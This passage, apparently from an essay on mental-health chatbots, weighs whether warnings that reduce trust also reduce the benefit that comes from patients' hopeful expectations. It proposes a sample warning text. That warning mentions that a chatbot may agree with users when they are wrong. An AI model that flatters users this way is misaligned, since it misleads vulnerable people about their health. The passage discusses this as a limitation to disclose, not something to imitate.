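People who expect treatment to help tend to benefit more from it, which is a difficulty for all of these remedies. *A meta-analysis of the association between patients' early treatment outcome expectation and their posttreatment outcomes* (Constantino, Vîslă and colleagues, 2018) combined 81 samples with 12,722 psychotherapy patients. The correlation between early outcome expectations and later results was 0.18, equivalent to an effect size of 0.36. If a warning lowers expectations, it might also make the treatment less effective.

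Zhou's cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations. If a warning lowered outcome expectations by the same amount, and the whole 0.18 correlation between expectations and outcomes were causal, users' outcomes would be roughly 0.08 standard deviations worse (0.45 × 0.18). That is a small effect, but the pooled trials of generative chatbots found an average benefit of only 0.30, so the warning would remove about a quarter of it.

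The true harm from lowering expectations may be smaller. Expectations account for only about 3% of the differences in patients' results. Some of that link may not be causal, because patients with milder problems or good experiences of earlier treatment have reason to expect more and may do better anyway. The cards may also have lowered trust in health information without lowering hope of feeling better.

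Expectations could matter more with a chatbot than with a therapist. If users' expectations explain why ordinary ChatGPT did about as well as ChatMind, a warning that lowers them might remove much of the chatbot's benefit. Therapists can also rebuild a disappointed client's hope over the following weeks, while someone who loses faith in an app can delete it.

Warnings can correct overtrust in a chatbot without taking away hope, because the two can concern different things. Someone can expect to feel less depressed after a month with a chatbot and also know that it can't diagnose bipolar disorder, judge whether they are in danger or decide whether they should stop taking olanzapine. Expecting to feel better might help treatment work, but overtrusting the chatbot with those other tasks adds nothing to that effect. A warning should therefore correct the overtrust and leave the hope of feeling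 better alone, as long as that hope is justified.

For a well-tested therapy chatbot, the message might be: "In trials, people with mild depression often felt better after several weeks with programs like this one. It can't tell how ill you are or send help in an emergency, and it may agree with you when you are wrong. Talk to a doctor before you change any medication." For a general-purpose chatbot, the first sentence would have to claim less, because there is less evidence.

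Zhang's experiment gives this reply some support, since the warning did not put students off the chatbot, but it could not measure whether anyone felt better. A better test would give people the same therapy chatbot with different introductions, then compare their symptoms and how they respond to bad advice.

Realistic expectations may also protect people from disappointment. If Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon's fictional Jane had expected less of her chatbot, it would still have helped her for months, and she might have called her therapist sooner when she became suicidal.

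Some benefits may depend on a false belief, such as that the chatbot cares about its user. For a lonely person with mild symptoms, correcting that belief could do more harm than good, at least for a while. But a company can't know which users will later ask the chatbot they trust whether to stop their medication.
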